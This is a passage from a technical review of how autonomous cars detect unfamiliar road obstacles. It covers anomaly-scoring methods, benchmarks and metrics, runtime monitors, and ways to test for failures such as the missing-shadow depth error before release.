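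The extra class matters because normal training treats any unlabelled object as background, so detectors learn to ignore it. On RoadObstacle, a set of photographs of objects that researchers placed on roads, the retrained detector found 474 of 557 obstacles and raised 471 false alarms. A detector trained only on ordinary street scenes found 142. VOS, an older method that creates artificial outliers in the network's internal signals instead of in the picture, found 16. VOS changes how a detector classifies the boxes it proposes, but doesn't make it propose boxes for objects it would otherwise ignore.

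Even the retrained detector missed 683 of 1,928 obstacles on Lost and Found, or 35%.

### Rebuilding the road

Reconstruction methods use a network that has learned to reproduce ordinary street scenes. If $x_i$ is a pixel of the camera image and $\hat{x}_i$ is the same pixel in the reconstruction, the basic anomaly score is

$$s_i = |x_i-\hat{x}_i|$$

Methods such as JSR-Net and DaCUP use a network that should reproduce asphalt well and a ladder badly. They probably struggle with low contrast, because a grey plank on grey asphalt differs little from the bare road the network would generate in its place. A puddle or a fresh patch of tar could differ a lot from the network's output and cause a false alarm.

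### Searching by description

Open-vocabulary models learn from images paired with text, so they can search for things that nobody labelled as a class. CLIP, the best known, converts an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers, $v$ and $t$, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

$$\text{sim}(v,t) = \frac{v\cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|}$$

*Vision and Language* (2026) compares each frame from a forward camera with phrases such as "hazard on the road". This covers many hazards at once, but it produces only one number per frame, so it doesn't locate the hazard. *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each object detected by lidar with a sentence for every known class and flags the object if it resembles none of them.

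Prompt wording can matter a great deal. In *WayPOP*, Mohan, Luz and colleagues (2026) tested five open-vocabulary segmentation models with prompts such as "obstacle", "debris" and "road hazard". Four scored close to zero on unknown objects. The fifth, ODISE, did much better, but its score varied substantially between six sets of prompts. Open-vocabulary models that draw boxes around objects seem to perform better, and one held the best published score on RoadObstacle before Ilyas and colleagues' detector.

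### Does it stand out from the road?

Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, search for gaps in the road instead of for objects. They use SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model, and mark a few points in the image where the road should be. SAM 2 returns a logit $\ell$ for each pixel, which is high where the pixel belongs to the road, and the anomaly score is

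$$s = 1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}$$

The method groups the pixels that score above 0.5 into segments, then checks each segment against a depth map from Depth Anything V2. It compares the median depth inside the segment with the median in a ring of road around it:

$$\Delta = |\text{median}_{\text{inside}} - \text{median}_{\text{ring}}|$$

The method discards segments with almost no difference. This is meant to remove manhole covers and painted markings, which lie flush with the road.

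The missing-shadow failure could cause this check to delete a real obstacle that SAM 2 had correctly flagged. If the depth map shows flat road where a low object stands, the estimated depth changes with height in the image in the same way inside the segment as in the ring, so the two medians may nearly agree. Varghese and colleagues limit this risk by setting the threshold at a thousandth of the image's depth range. Their method also searches only the road region, so it would probably miss a load overhanging at 2 m, which appears above the horizon.

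### Three ways to score a detector

Two of the usual scores count pixels or lidar points. Lowering the alarm threshold step by step flags more and more of them. At each step, precision $P_n$ is the share of flagged points that belong to unknown objects, and recall $R_n$ is the share of unknown-object points that the detector has flagged. Average precision (AP) combines the two:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n-R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

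It reaches 100% if every obstacle point scores higher than every normal one.

The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of normal points that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the obstacle points. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports an FPR95 of 10.61% on STU's validation scans. Those scans contain about 194 million points, of which only 87,499 belong to unknown objects. At that rate, the detector flags 20.55 million normal points, or about 250 for each obstacle point caught.

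Object-level scores count whole objects. A detection usually counts as correct if it overlaps the labelled object by more than half, measured as intersection over union. With $TP$ correct detections, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Panoptic quality multiplies this score by the average overlap of the correct detections. Both scores can be stricter than driving requires. If a detector marks only the left third of a sofa, the sofa counts as a miss and the marked part as a false alarm, even though the car would probably still brake.

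Pixel scores can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels has two obstacles in view. A sofa 2 m wide and 0.8 m high, 20 m ahead, covers 16,000 pixels, while a half-metre box 85 m ahead covers about 138. If a detector gives every sofa pixel a higher score than any normal pixel but misses the box completely, its recall is above 99% with no false alarms. Its AP is therefore at least 99% and its FPR95 is zero, even though it found only one of the two objects. At 104 km/h, the car has enough room to stop for the box but not for the sofa.

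Real results show a similar gap, although false alarms explain much of it.

| Method | Test data | Pixel or point AP | Object F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varghese and colleagues | RoadObstacle | 51.3% | 43.2% |
| Varghese and colleagues | Street Obstacle Sequences | 93.3% | 33.7% |
| DaCUP | Street Obstacle Sequences | 93.6% | 20.3% |
| JSR-Net | Street Obstacle Sequences | 87.0% | 10.0% |
| Li and colleagues | STU (lidar) | 61.3% | 31.3% |

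Varghese and colleagues got an F1 of only 2.9% on the Street Obstacle Sequences, a set of 20 videos, before they filtered out the car's own bonnet, small fragments and flat segments. The pixel AP stayed at 93.3% because the filtering didn't change the anomaly scores.

That clean-up discards every segment smaller than 200 pixels. With the 2,000-pixel focal length above, a half-metre box falls below that size beyond about 71 m. Although the clean-up contributed more to the object score on these videos than any other step, it would delete the box at 85 m even if SAM 2 had flagged it perfectly.

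### From Lost and Found to STU

The early benchmarks used only cameras. For Lost and Found (2016), researchers placed small obstacles on German streets and filmed them with a stereo camera. Fishyscapes reused some of those images and added others with pasted-in objects. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) added RoadObstacle and RoadAnomaly. RoadAnomaly is a set of web photographs with strange objects anywhere in the scene. As *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out, the standard scoring for all three benchmarks ignores everything outside the road region, so a false alarm on a wall or hedge does not lower a method's score.

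CODA took rare objects from existing driving datasets, some of which include lidar. Cars actually encountered these objects, but Nekrasov and colleagues note that some of them, such as traffic cones, may also appear in the training data.

Ilyas and colleagues report the best object-level results on these camera sets in OoDIS, a common test. Their average precision for whole objects, averaged over increasingly strict overlap requirements, is 57.6% on RoadObstacle, 39.2% on Fishyscapes and 29.4% on RoadAnomaly. RoadAnomaly's viewpoints differ most from a car's, and it contains dense groups such as flocks of sheep.

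STU (2025) was the first public dataset to combine real road obstacles with a modern high-resolution lidar and cameras all around the car. Of its 70 sequences with unknown objects, 68 are staged. Two spotters watched for traffic on a quiet road while a third person put down the objects and a driver recorded them while driving at up to 50 km/h. Most of the objects are less than a metre high, and an object counts only in scans where at least five laser points hit it.

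Li and colleagues' method reached an AP of 61.3% on STU's hidden test set, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier method they list, and the benchmark's creators verified the 61.3% score. Waabi's occupancy network, a different kind of system, reached 81.6% on STU. The choice of invented obstacles mattered a lot. On the validation set, Li and colleagues' full method scored 74.2%, but it scored 2.1% when they trained it instead on leftover real objects such as bins and parking meters. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which also trains on artificial outliers, reached 10.7%.

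The object-level results are much weaker. Li and colleagues' method found 25.6% of the objects in the test set, while a basic confidence method that uses only the largest logit found 26.1%. However, the new method raised far fewer false alarms. The published scores imply about 1.5 for every object it found, compared with about 89 for the basic method. That makes the new method much more usable in a car, but by this measure it still misses about three quarters of the objects within 50 m. Some of those misses will be objects that it detected only in part.

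Adding cameras to lidar has helped less than it first appears. ReinSeg raised validation AP from 27.5% for an earlier lidar-only method to 35.7%, but its added module reached 33.0% without any images. When Zhang and colleagues gave ReinSeg images from a different place on the same drive, AP fell only to 35.0%. It should have fallen much further if the cameras were providing a second view of the obstacle, so they seem to contribute mostly general context, such as the type of road.

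### Bad weather and 670 inserted objects

STU contains only clear weather. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) adds night, cloud, rain and snow, with 33 sequences of unknown objects recorded by six cameras and a 128-beam lidar. The objects include ladders, foam blocks and shopping carts. Some were already on or beside the road, and the researchers placed the others. Unlike STU, the dataset also labels the known classes in these scenes, so researchers can check whether a method that is better at finding unknown objects, such as ladders, has become worse at recognizing known ones, such as pedestrians. Yan and colleagues also fix the alarm threshold on one set of scenes before testing on another, as a car's developer would have to.

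They conclude that unseen objects remain a major challenge for lidar and combined systems. Users of the dataset should look at each weather condition separately, because 77% of the obstacle points in the test set come from clear scenes, and night, rain and snow have only two test sequences each.

*WayPOP* has far more variety. Mohan and colleagues took about 670 objects from online libraries of 3D models and rendered them into recordings of real drives by Waymo's cars. They first filtered out 3D models that resembled a known class, such as cars. Each object stays at a fixed spot in the scene, so it appears in the right place in all five cameras as the car moves. The researchers also calculated the matching lidar returns. The dataset contains 21,300 images.

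The best method, PoDS, reached a panoptic quality of 34.6% and an F1 of 43.4% for unknown objects. If it raised as many false alarms as it missed objects, it found about 43% of the objects. On a second set of more varied models, its panoptic quality was 31.1%. Tracking unknown objects was also hard. Even with perfect outlines as input, the DEVA tracker scored only 61.6% for keeping each object's identity across frames and cameras. Tracking matters in practice, since the Uber car in Tempe failed partly because it kept discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions.

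In *WayPOP*, Mohan and colleagues put smaller objects near the car and larger ones far away. This keeps the objects visible but leaves out many of the small, distant obstacles that matter most at speed, which makes detection easier than it would be on a motorway.

### What the scores leave out

STU's scores cover only distances up to 50 m, so they are relevant only at speeds up to about 78 km/h, the fastest a car can travel and still stop within 50 m, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s².

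The scores also don't reflect how early a system detects an obstacle. The time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed, so an obstacle 50 m away leaves 6 s at 30 km/h but only 1.7 s at 104 km/h. If one system detects an obstacle only in the first half of a sequence and another only in the second half, they could get the same score averaged over frames, but only the first gives the car time to stop. COOOL, the collection of about 200 hazard videos used in *Vision and Language*, is a better basis for measuring how much warning a system gives, because annotators marked when each hazard became visible and when it became dangerous.

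The results also don't separate objects with a visible contact shadow from those without one. DriveOSS groups its objects by function, such as furniture or tools, and its scenes by weather. If few of the objects lacked a visible shadow, a network could do well in every group and still miss most of those that did. Lidar scores can't reveal this weakness, because lidar doesn't use shadows.

A car that detects an object may still fail to respond to it. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), from the University of Limerick and Valeo, tested six recent driving models that plan a path from camera images. When objects appeared in the car's path, the models reacted weakly and often barely at all. After brief extra training on edited scenes, one of them, ReCogDrive, braked much harder, including for objects it hadn't trained on and in fully real scenes. Its weak response was therefore at least partly because it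 hadn't learned to react, and a higher anomaly score alone would not have fixed that.

### Unknown to whom?

Researchers usually call an object unknown if it has no class in the driving dataset. This definition made sense when networks learned only from that dataset, but SAM 2, CLIP and Depth Anything V2 learned from enormous image collections that almost certainly include objects rarely seen on the road, such as chairs.

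Even PoDS had some help, because Mohan and colleagues trained it on street scenes with pasted-in objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects such as dogs and refrigerators. ODISE's results also suggest that familiarity with the objects matters. Its panoptic quality was 30.9% on the *WayPOP* objects from a library with standard category names, but 23.6% on the more varied set. Mohan and colleagues think the recognizable names made the first set easier.

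A network may detect a fridge because it generalizes well or because it has learned from many images of fridges. The reason makes no difference to the car's passengers, but it matters for predicting the next failure. If a high score comes from familiarity with photographed objects, it gives little assurance that the network will detect a crushed, burnt or half-wrapped object that resembles none of them. Ilyas and colleagues similarly point out that outlier training works less well when the training outliers don't resemble the real anomalies.

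### A monitor in the car

A manufacturer could run one of these methods as a runtime monitor, which is software that checks the main system while the car drives. Processing time is not the main difficulty. ReinSeg takes 46 ms per scan on a powerful desktop graphics card, and a car at 104 km/h travels 1.3 m in that time.

Deciding what the car should do when the alarm goes off is harder. Slowing gently while it checks the alarm can prevent a crash. Suppose the alarm comes when an object is 100 m ahead of a car doing 29 m/s (104 km/h), and confirming it takes 1.2 s. If the car keeps its speed, it has 65 m left when it starts braking at 6 m/s², and it hits the object at about 28 km/h. If it slows at 2 m/s² during those 1.2 s and then brakes at 6 m/s², it stops about 8 m before the object. If the alarm was false, the car has only slowed to 96 km/h.

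This works only if the alarm includes the object's position. A single hazard score for the whole frame can justify slowing down or alerting a supervising driver, but the car can't use it to steer round the object. A segmentation method shows where the object is in the image, but not how far away it is. If the distance comes from a depth map that shows flat road, a fridge 20 m away may seem to be nearly 30 m away, so the car would detect the fridge but misjudge its distance. Taking the distance at the object's lowest edge would avoid this error for a fridge standing on the road, but not for a hanging chain.

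The most serious problem is a monitor that fails together with the main network. Kösel and colleagues' method checks only objects that the lidar detector has already found, so it can correct a wrong class but can't recover a missed obstacle. A confidence score computed from the main network's outputs has a similar limit, since it gives no warning when the network confidently labels an armchair as road. A monitor with its own sensor and training data is less likely to make the same errors as the main network, but small, dark and distant objects are hard for almost any system to detect.

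A monitor's overall detection rate is therefore a poor measure of its value as a backup. Suppose the main network misses 50 of 1,000 unusual obstacles, and a monitor detects 800 of the same 1,000. If their misses are independent, the monitor catches about 40 of the 50. But the 200 obstacles the monitor misses could include all 50 or none of them. To find out how many it catches, a developer has to run both systems on the same obstacles and count the monitor's alarms among those the main network missed.

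## Which constructed tests could expose the failure before release?

Driving records and the benchmarks for unknown objects do not separate obstacles with a visible contact shadow from obstacles without one. A manufacturer that wants to know whether its network relies on the shadow has to construct that comparison. It can edit images, simulate drives, put real objects on a closed track or run new software silently on cars in service. Each method is generally more realistic than the one before it but gives the tester less control over the shadow.

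### What to record in every test

Testers cannot tell from a crash alone what went wrong. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 50 km/h in four runs. With a half-second delay before braking at 6 m/s², it needs 23 m to stop.

| First detection | Estimated distance | What the car does | Impact speed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | Drives on | 50 km/h | Missed |
| At 15 m | Correct | Brakes at once | 35 km/h | Missed until too late |
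| At 40 m | 50% too far | Brakes when the obstacle seems 23 m away | 35 km/h | Wrong distance |
| At 40 m | Correct | Drives on | 50 km/h | Wrong response |

Impact speed alone cannot distinguish a late detection from a distance error, or a complete miss from a wrong response. Testers therefore also need to record the true distance at first detection, the car's distance estimates from then on, and when and how hard the car braked. Whether detection came early enough depends on the car's speed, so it helps to calculate a margin $M$, the detection distance minus the stopping distance.

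If a car first detects a box 60 m ahead, the margin $M$ is +37 m at 50 km/h but −24 m at 104 km/h. For release decisions, an obstacle with a negative margin should count as missed.

Some recent driving models write a short explanation before they plan a path, which helps testers tell whether a model missed an obstacle or noticed it and responded wrongly. *ReactBench-AD* tested two such models, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, by inserting pedestrians into the car's path. In the vast majority of cases, the explanation changed to mention the pedestrian and call for slowing down or stopping, but the planned path usually didn't slow the car enough. Even in the best case, a standing pedestrian whom the car would reach in 2 s, 62% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans were unsafe.

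A driving model's written explanation may have little to do with the path it plans. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes how to check this by editing out the object that the explanation names, running the model again and comparing both the explanation and the path with the originals.

### Two pictures that differ only in the shadow

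The easiest way to test for the missing-shadow failure is with a pair of images. The tester inserts an object into a recorded street scene at a known distance, makes a second copy without the dark region beneath the object, and runs the network on both. Only the shadow differs, so it must cause any change in the depth map. Van Dijk and de Croon did this by hand with the fridge and the dog.

*ReactBench-AD* shows how to make such edits carefully. Its software fits a plane to the lidar points around the chosen spot, so that the object stands on the road, and renders a 3D model of the object through each camera's lens. It hides any part of the object that should be behind something real, and checks that no pixel has changed outside the object and its shadow. Every object gets a contact shadow, and omitting it would produce the other half of the pair.

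Many other benchmarks instead use a general image editor to add the hazard. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) made 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes this way in *ExceptionDrive*. A person checked 168 of the edits and accepted 163, so the pictures are mostly plausible. But such an editor draws whatever shadow suits the scene, and the tester can't easily vary the shadow alone.

Editing an image can also change a network's output for reasons unrelated to the tester's hypothesis. To account for this, Ali and colleagues made the same edit to the regions they were studying and to matched control regions, and counted only the difference. They tested four explanations for depth errors this way and found support for one. Enlarging the image helped more at object boundaries than elsewhere, but brightening, adding texture and increasing the resolution of thin objects had no reliable effect. A shadow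 test needs similar controls. If a dark band painted on empty road also produces an obstacle in the depth map, the band is causing false alarms as well as helping the network detect real objects such as fridges.

There is fairly good evidence that edited images predict both failures and improvements on real ones, at least for familiar objects. *ReactBench-AD* used unedited photographs with a nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 m ahead and changed only the speed reported to the driving model. Three models that had barely reacted to pasted-in objects also failed this test. With 1.5 s left before a collision, at most 1% of their plans were safe, although gentle braking would have been enough. After extra training on edited scenes, one of the models, ReCogDrive, produced safe plans in 54.2% of these real scenes, up from 6.8%.

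The evidence is more mixed for unusual objects. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, took 179 photographs from the Lost and Found dataset and used an image generator to replace the real object in each with about 20 invented ones. The table shows the share of objects that each of three detectors missed. Two of the detectors search for objects that match a phrase, and the table uses the phrase that worked best for each on the real objects.

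| Detector | Real objects missed | Invented objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 14% | 16% |
| YOLO-World | 26% | 49% |
| Faster R-CNN | 79% | 38% |

A developer who tested only with the invented objects would have judged Grounding DINO's performance about right, but would have ranked Faster R-CNN above YOLO-World, even though Faster R-CNN is far worse on real objects. Some of Faster R-CNN's successes may have been luck, since it raised about 11 false alarms per edited image. Results on edited and real images can evidently agree for one network but not for another, so each manufacturer has to compare the two using its own software.

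Image pairs cannot show how often a car will encounter an object without a visible shadow, or whether lidar or radar would have detected it. Most also test only a single moment, and a car that plans badly in one frame might correct itself in the next. *ReactBench-AD* lists this among its limitations.

### Simulated roads and re-rendered drives

In a simulator, the car's decisions affect what it sees next (a closed loop), so testers can measure whether it stops in time. Older simulators are built like video games. CARLA, the most widely used in research, draws roads and vehicles from a stock of 3D models. Newer ones fit a model to a recorded drive, often using millions of small translucent blobs (a method called Gaussian splatting). They can then render the same street from positions where the camera never was.

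*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) applied the paired design in the CARLA simulator, using 100 pairs of routes with the same road and traffic. One route in each pair has a standard CARLA situation, and the other has an unfamiliar version of it, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Seven driving models completed on average 22.8% fewer unfamiliar routes than standard ones. A rule-based driver that the simulator gave the true position of every object completed 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes, so nearly all of them could be completed.

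In their most extreme scenario, a wall blocks the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. All four models they analysed closely failed completely, including TransFuser++, which has lidar. Another of the four, PlanT 2.0, receives object positions from the simulator instead of images, so the picture cannot have caused its failure. It probably failed because it had never learned to stop for a wall, which may also partly explain the other failures.

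Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their results transfer directly to real roads. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead. It can create false confidence, because the simulated world is too easy and hides failures that happen in reality, or it can raise false alarms, where a flaw in the simulation makes the car fail and wastes engineers' time.

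For the missing shadow, the bigger danger is false confidence, because a simulator that draws a dark shadow under every object will never trigger the failure. Re-rendered drives don't solve this, because the recording usually stores light and shadow as part of the road surface. A fridge added to the scene has no recorded shadow, so the simulator's developers have to invent one, and the test result may depend on how they do it. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that two participants named lighting and shadows among the effects that are costly or difficult to reproduce faithfully.

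A tester can check whether a simulator is good enough by running the same software on real and simulated versions of the same scene. *DecoupleGS* (2026) reports that the planning network UniAD had an average path error of 0.76 m with real images, 0.82 m with the project's own re-rendered images, and between 0.94 and 1.15 m with three other simulators. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reports a larger difference in closed-loop driving. The software consistently failed to complete the scenario in an ordinary simulator, but with re-rendered images it completed every run and followed a path closer to the real one. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

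These comparisons favour re-rendering, but road and simulated tests can have similar averages and different failures. For example, a car could fail 10 of 100 tests on the road and a different 10 in simulation. A tester has to compare the results test by test and include tests with unusual objects.

Much of the literature offers weaker evidence than this. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports 9,726 simulated scenarios in its main experiment but only a limited set of checks with a physical vehicle, which confirmed that perception got worse in the expected way. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares a simulator that generates its images with one that reconstructs recorded drives, but agreement between the two would not show that either matches real driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies and found that only 61 combined different kinds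 of measurement, such as sensor accuracy and driving behaviour.

### Real objects on a closed track

On a track, testers put a real object in the lane and drive the complete car towards it at a set speed while an independent positioning system records the true distance. Because the light, sensors and brakes are real, this is the most direct way to measure detection distance, distance error and the car's response together.

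Testers can vary an object's shadow by repeating a run under heavy cloud and in sunshine, or with the sun behind the camera so that the shadow falls on the far side of the object. They can also lay a matt black sheet on the road against the object's near edge, as a physical version of the band that van Dijk and de Croon painted. If the car detects a pale box much earlier with the sheet than without it, the network probably relies on a dark lower edge.

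It is hard to make test objects that are both safe to hit and realistic on radar. A foam fridge spares the car in a collision, but it reflects radio waves far less than a metal one, so the test underestimates radar's performance. Official test targets imitate radar echoes, but only those of familiar shapes such as cars and people. A tester can use a real fridge if a separate system automatically steers or brakes the car at the last moment without interfering with the measurement.

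A track also has little traffic, few backgrounds and only the day's weather. Mixed reality reduces some of these limits by inserting virtual objects into the live sensor data of a real car on a real track. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran matching tests in pure simulation, with a real car that received only simulated images, in mixed reality and with real obstacles. They concluded that mixed reality reproduced the real failures best, and that differences in what the sensors receive mattered more than differences in how the car moves.

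That result supports testing with real camera images whenever possible. But the study used a small model car indoors, with a depth sensor with a 5 m range, and the largest track was 6 m long. A full-size car at 104 km/h has to detect debris at 85 m, where a virtual object a few pixels high may behave quite differently from a real one.

Informal tests resemble track tests but usually lack controls. In a March 2025 video, the YouTube creator Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot towards a wall painted to look like the road behind it. The Tesla went through the wall, while a car with lidar stopped. The test shows that the failure was possible with that car, software and wall, but not how often it would happen. Without a run at a plain wall, it also cannot show that the painting was the cause. PlanT 2.0's failure in simulation suggests that a car may hit a painted wall for reasons other than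 the painting.

A single run also gives little evidence about the failure rate, whether the car passes or fails. At 95% confidence, one failure in one attempt is consistent with any failure rate above 5%, and one success is consistent with any failure rate below 95%. Even these limits hold only if the film-maker would have published either result.

### Running new software silently

Manufacturers can install new software on cars in service without letting it steer or brake, which developers often call shadow mode. While a person or other software drives, the new version uses the car's sensor data to compute what it would have done. The car stores the moments when this differs from what the driver or active software did, and the developers review them.

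Of the four methods, only this one tests with the objects and lighting of real roads, at the frequencies at which they occur there. It can test detection and distance well, but only with an independent reference such as lidar. If both versions output flat road where a plank lies, their outputs match and the car stores nothing.

Silent running is much weaker at testing the response. If the human driver brakes gently 60 m before a mattress, the silent software never has to deal with the mattress at 30 m. Once the software's choice differs from the driver's, the car follows the driver's, and what would have happened under the software's control is a guess. In their survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues cite research in which different inputs caused failures in closed-loop tests than in tests on fixed recordings. Silent running and actual driving could differ in the same way.

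Collecting enough rare objects also takes time. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and meets an unusual obstacle once per million miles, it needs about 75 weeks to meet 299 of them. A larger fleet would meet them sooner, but few of them would lack a visible shadow. There is little good public evidence on how well silent running predicts a new release's behaviour, because manufacturers own both the logs and the results.

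### Working through a test plan

Suppose a manufacturer chooses 50 unusual objects, 3 shadow conditions (none, faint and dark), 5 distances, 4 kinds of lighting, 3 positions in the lane and 3 camera pitches (nose down, level and nose up). The number of combinations is

$$50 \times 3 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 = 27{,}000$$

A computer that processes 10 edited images a second can run all 27,000 tests in 45 minutes. On a track, each drive toward the obstacle covers all five distances, so the tests would require 5,400 runs. At ten minutes each, these would take 900 hours, plus time spent waiting for the right weather.

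A common way to shorten such a plan is to cover every pair of settings at least once. Each test can contain only one of the 250 pairs of object and distance, so this takes at least 250 tests. With a suitable arrangement, those tests also cover all the other pairs, such as each lighting with each pitch. On the track, distance does not have to be set separately, so the minimum is 50 × 4, or 200 runs, which take about 33 hours.

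Testing every pair of conditions can still miss failures that depend on three conditions at once. With 250 tests, each object appears at each distance exactly once, so each of those combinations is tested under only one of the three shadow conditions. If the network misses a white box only at 40 m without a shadow, the plan has a one in three chance of including that case.

For this failure, it makes more sense to keep the 250 scenes and run each with all three shadow conditions. The resulting 750 images form 250 matched sets and include every combination of object, distance and shadow. Some sets will be physically odd, such as an object with no shadow in low sunshine from the side. They can still show what the network relies on, but they shouldn't count towards a miss rate.

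The network might detect the object in 240 of the 250 scenes with a dark shadow and in 215 without one, with all 25 changes going from detected to missed. If changes were independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance of this would be about 1 in 34 million. But the 25 misses might come from just five pale objects, each missed at all five distances. Counting each object once, the chance is 1 in 32. The network would certainly have a problem with those five objects, but the evidence that the problem extends to other objects would be much weaker than if the 25 misses came from 25 different objects.

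### Why 299 pictures of one fridge are not 299 trials

The same issue affects how many successes a manufacturer needs. By the exact version of the rule of three, 299 straight successes show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 5%. The manufacturer needs 2,995 straight successes to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

Such a test is hard to pass even for a good system. A network with a true miss rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of detecting 299 obstacles in a row. If the manufacturer allows one miss, it needs 473 trials to support the same claim.

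This assumes that the trials are independent. If a network detects a fridge in one picture, it will probably detect it in the next, because the features that made it easy to detect are still there. In the extreme case, the network detects each object in all of its pictures or in none, so 299 pictures of one fridge count as a single trial. A perfect result on all 27,000 combinations in the plan would then count as only 50 successful trials, one per object, which supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 6%.

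Reality usually lies between the extremes. If there are $m$ pictures in each group and the results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ pictures are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 299 pictures of one fridge are worth about three.

The results from Mütze and colleagues suggest that correlations of this size are realistic. They produced four sets of images from the same street scenes, each with newly generated objects, and counted Grounding DINO's misses in each scene. The counts in any two sets had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96. With 20 images per scene, that implies a correlation within a scene of very roughly 0.3 to 0.55. Their 3,539 edited images would then be equivalent to only about 300 to 500 independent ones. The counts had a lower correlation, 0.44 to 0.61, with misses of the real objects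 in the same scenes.

In these tests, Grounding DINO's misses depended more on the scene and the object's position in it than on what the object was. A tester who showed it 299 different objects at the same spot would therefore have learned less than one might expect from so many objects. MonoDepth's misses depended on the lower edge. Nobody knows in advance what a new network's misses depend on, so each trial should use a new object, scene and position.

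### Searching for failures

Most tests in a fixed plan cover cases that the car handles easily. An optimiser instead uses the results so far to choose the next test. It might start with the ten scenes, out of the 250, that have the smallest margin $M$, slightly change the distance, pitch or shadow in each, keep the changes that reduce the margin further, and repeat. This could find a miss that happens only at a pitch of 0.7°, which a plan with three fixed pitches would skip.

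Optimisers tend to find the same weakness many times, so a report of 500 failures could describe one pale box in 500 slightly different places. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), which concerns the inside of the car, gives the example of failing scenes that differ only in the angle of a piece of luggage. The paper therefore measures how varied the failures are. It also recreates failing scenes in reality to see whether the system still fails. Both checks would be useful for road obstacles.

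Generative models can produce objects that no tester would have thought of. Mütze and colleagues combined up to four random dictionary words into a prompt and had an image generator draw the result on the road. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) steered an image generator towards pictures that a detector would get wrong, and the detector failed on 6.58% of them. That percentage equals 5 out of 76, and the paper reports similarity scores for 76 images, so the true rate is quite uncertain. The failures included false detections and wrong classes as well as misses.

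Searching over positions may be more productive than searching over objects. Mütze and colleagues made 2,000 copies of one street scene, each with an object somewhere on the road, and found that Grounding DINO's misses clustered in particular places. The misses still clustered in another scene where the inserted object was always a robot. The locations of the clusters differed between scenes, so a tester can't learn them from one scene and avoid them in others. Testing three positions in the lane is probably too few to find such blind spots.

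A search is supposed to find an unusual number of failures, so its failure rate says nothing about the road. Importance sampling gets around this by choosing difficult cases deliberately often and then correcting for it. If $w_i$ is the share of such cases on real roads divided by their share in the test, and $x_i$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, the estimated miss rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i$$

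For example, suppose objects without a visible shadow are 2% of real encounters but half of a test with 1,000 objects. The network misses 50 of the 500 objects without a shadow and 2 of the other 500. The raw miss rate is 5.2%. The weights are 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96, which gives

$$\hat{p} = \frac{50 \times 0.04 + 2 \times 1.96}{1000} \approx 0.6\%$$

With this weighting, the two misses of ordinary objects contribute more to the estimate than the 50 misses of shadowless ones. This is right for estimating the overall miss rate, but with only two misses of ordinary objects, the estimate is shaky. It also depends on the assumption that shadowless objects make up 2% of encounters. If they made up 10%, the estimated rate would be about 1.4%. Their share has to come from road recordings, and recordings that a similar network selected may leave out these very objects.

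The correction doesn't work for failures that an optimiser found, because the optimiser chose each test based on earlier results. A tester can instead use the optimiser to find a difficult region, such as pale, flat-bottomed objects beyond 30 m, then draw random cases from that region and weight the results by the region's share of real encounters. To compare the importance of different failures, the tester should also multiply by the expected harm, because a missed mattress at 104 km/h matters more than a missed chain at walking pace.

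### Objects that developers have never seen

A test object loses most of its value once developers have trained their software on it. Before ReCogDrive received extra training, reacting to an inserted object raised its share of safe plans by only 0.5 percentage points. After 276 training steps with the same types of object, the gain was 41.4 points. For animals, which were not in the training images, it was 28.1 points. The animal test used fewer scenes, so the two gains aren't perfectly comparable, but a developer who reported only the 41.4-point gain would probably have overstated how well the model handles new objects.

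Developers can also fit their software to a test without training on it. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes an entry in a driving challenge whose developers used results on a public exam to choose the final version's training recipe, operating rules and even random seed. They disclose this, and the challenge ranks entries by a separate private test. Without that private test, the public score would have partly measured how many versions they had tried.

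With enough attempts, a manufacturer can pass even a secret test by chance. A system with a true miss rate of exactly 1% has only a 5% chance of detecting 299 objects in a row. If a manufacturer submits 20 versions with this miss rate, and their misses fall on different objects, the chance that at least one version passes is about 64%. The organisation that holds the objects therefore has to limit attempts or replace the objects between them.

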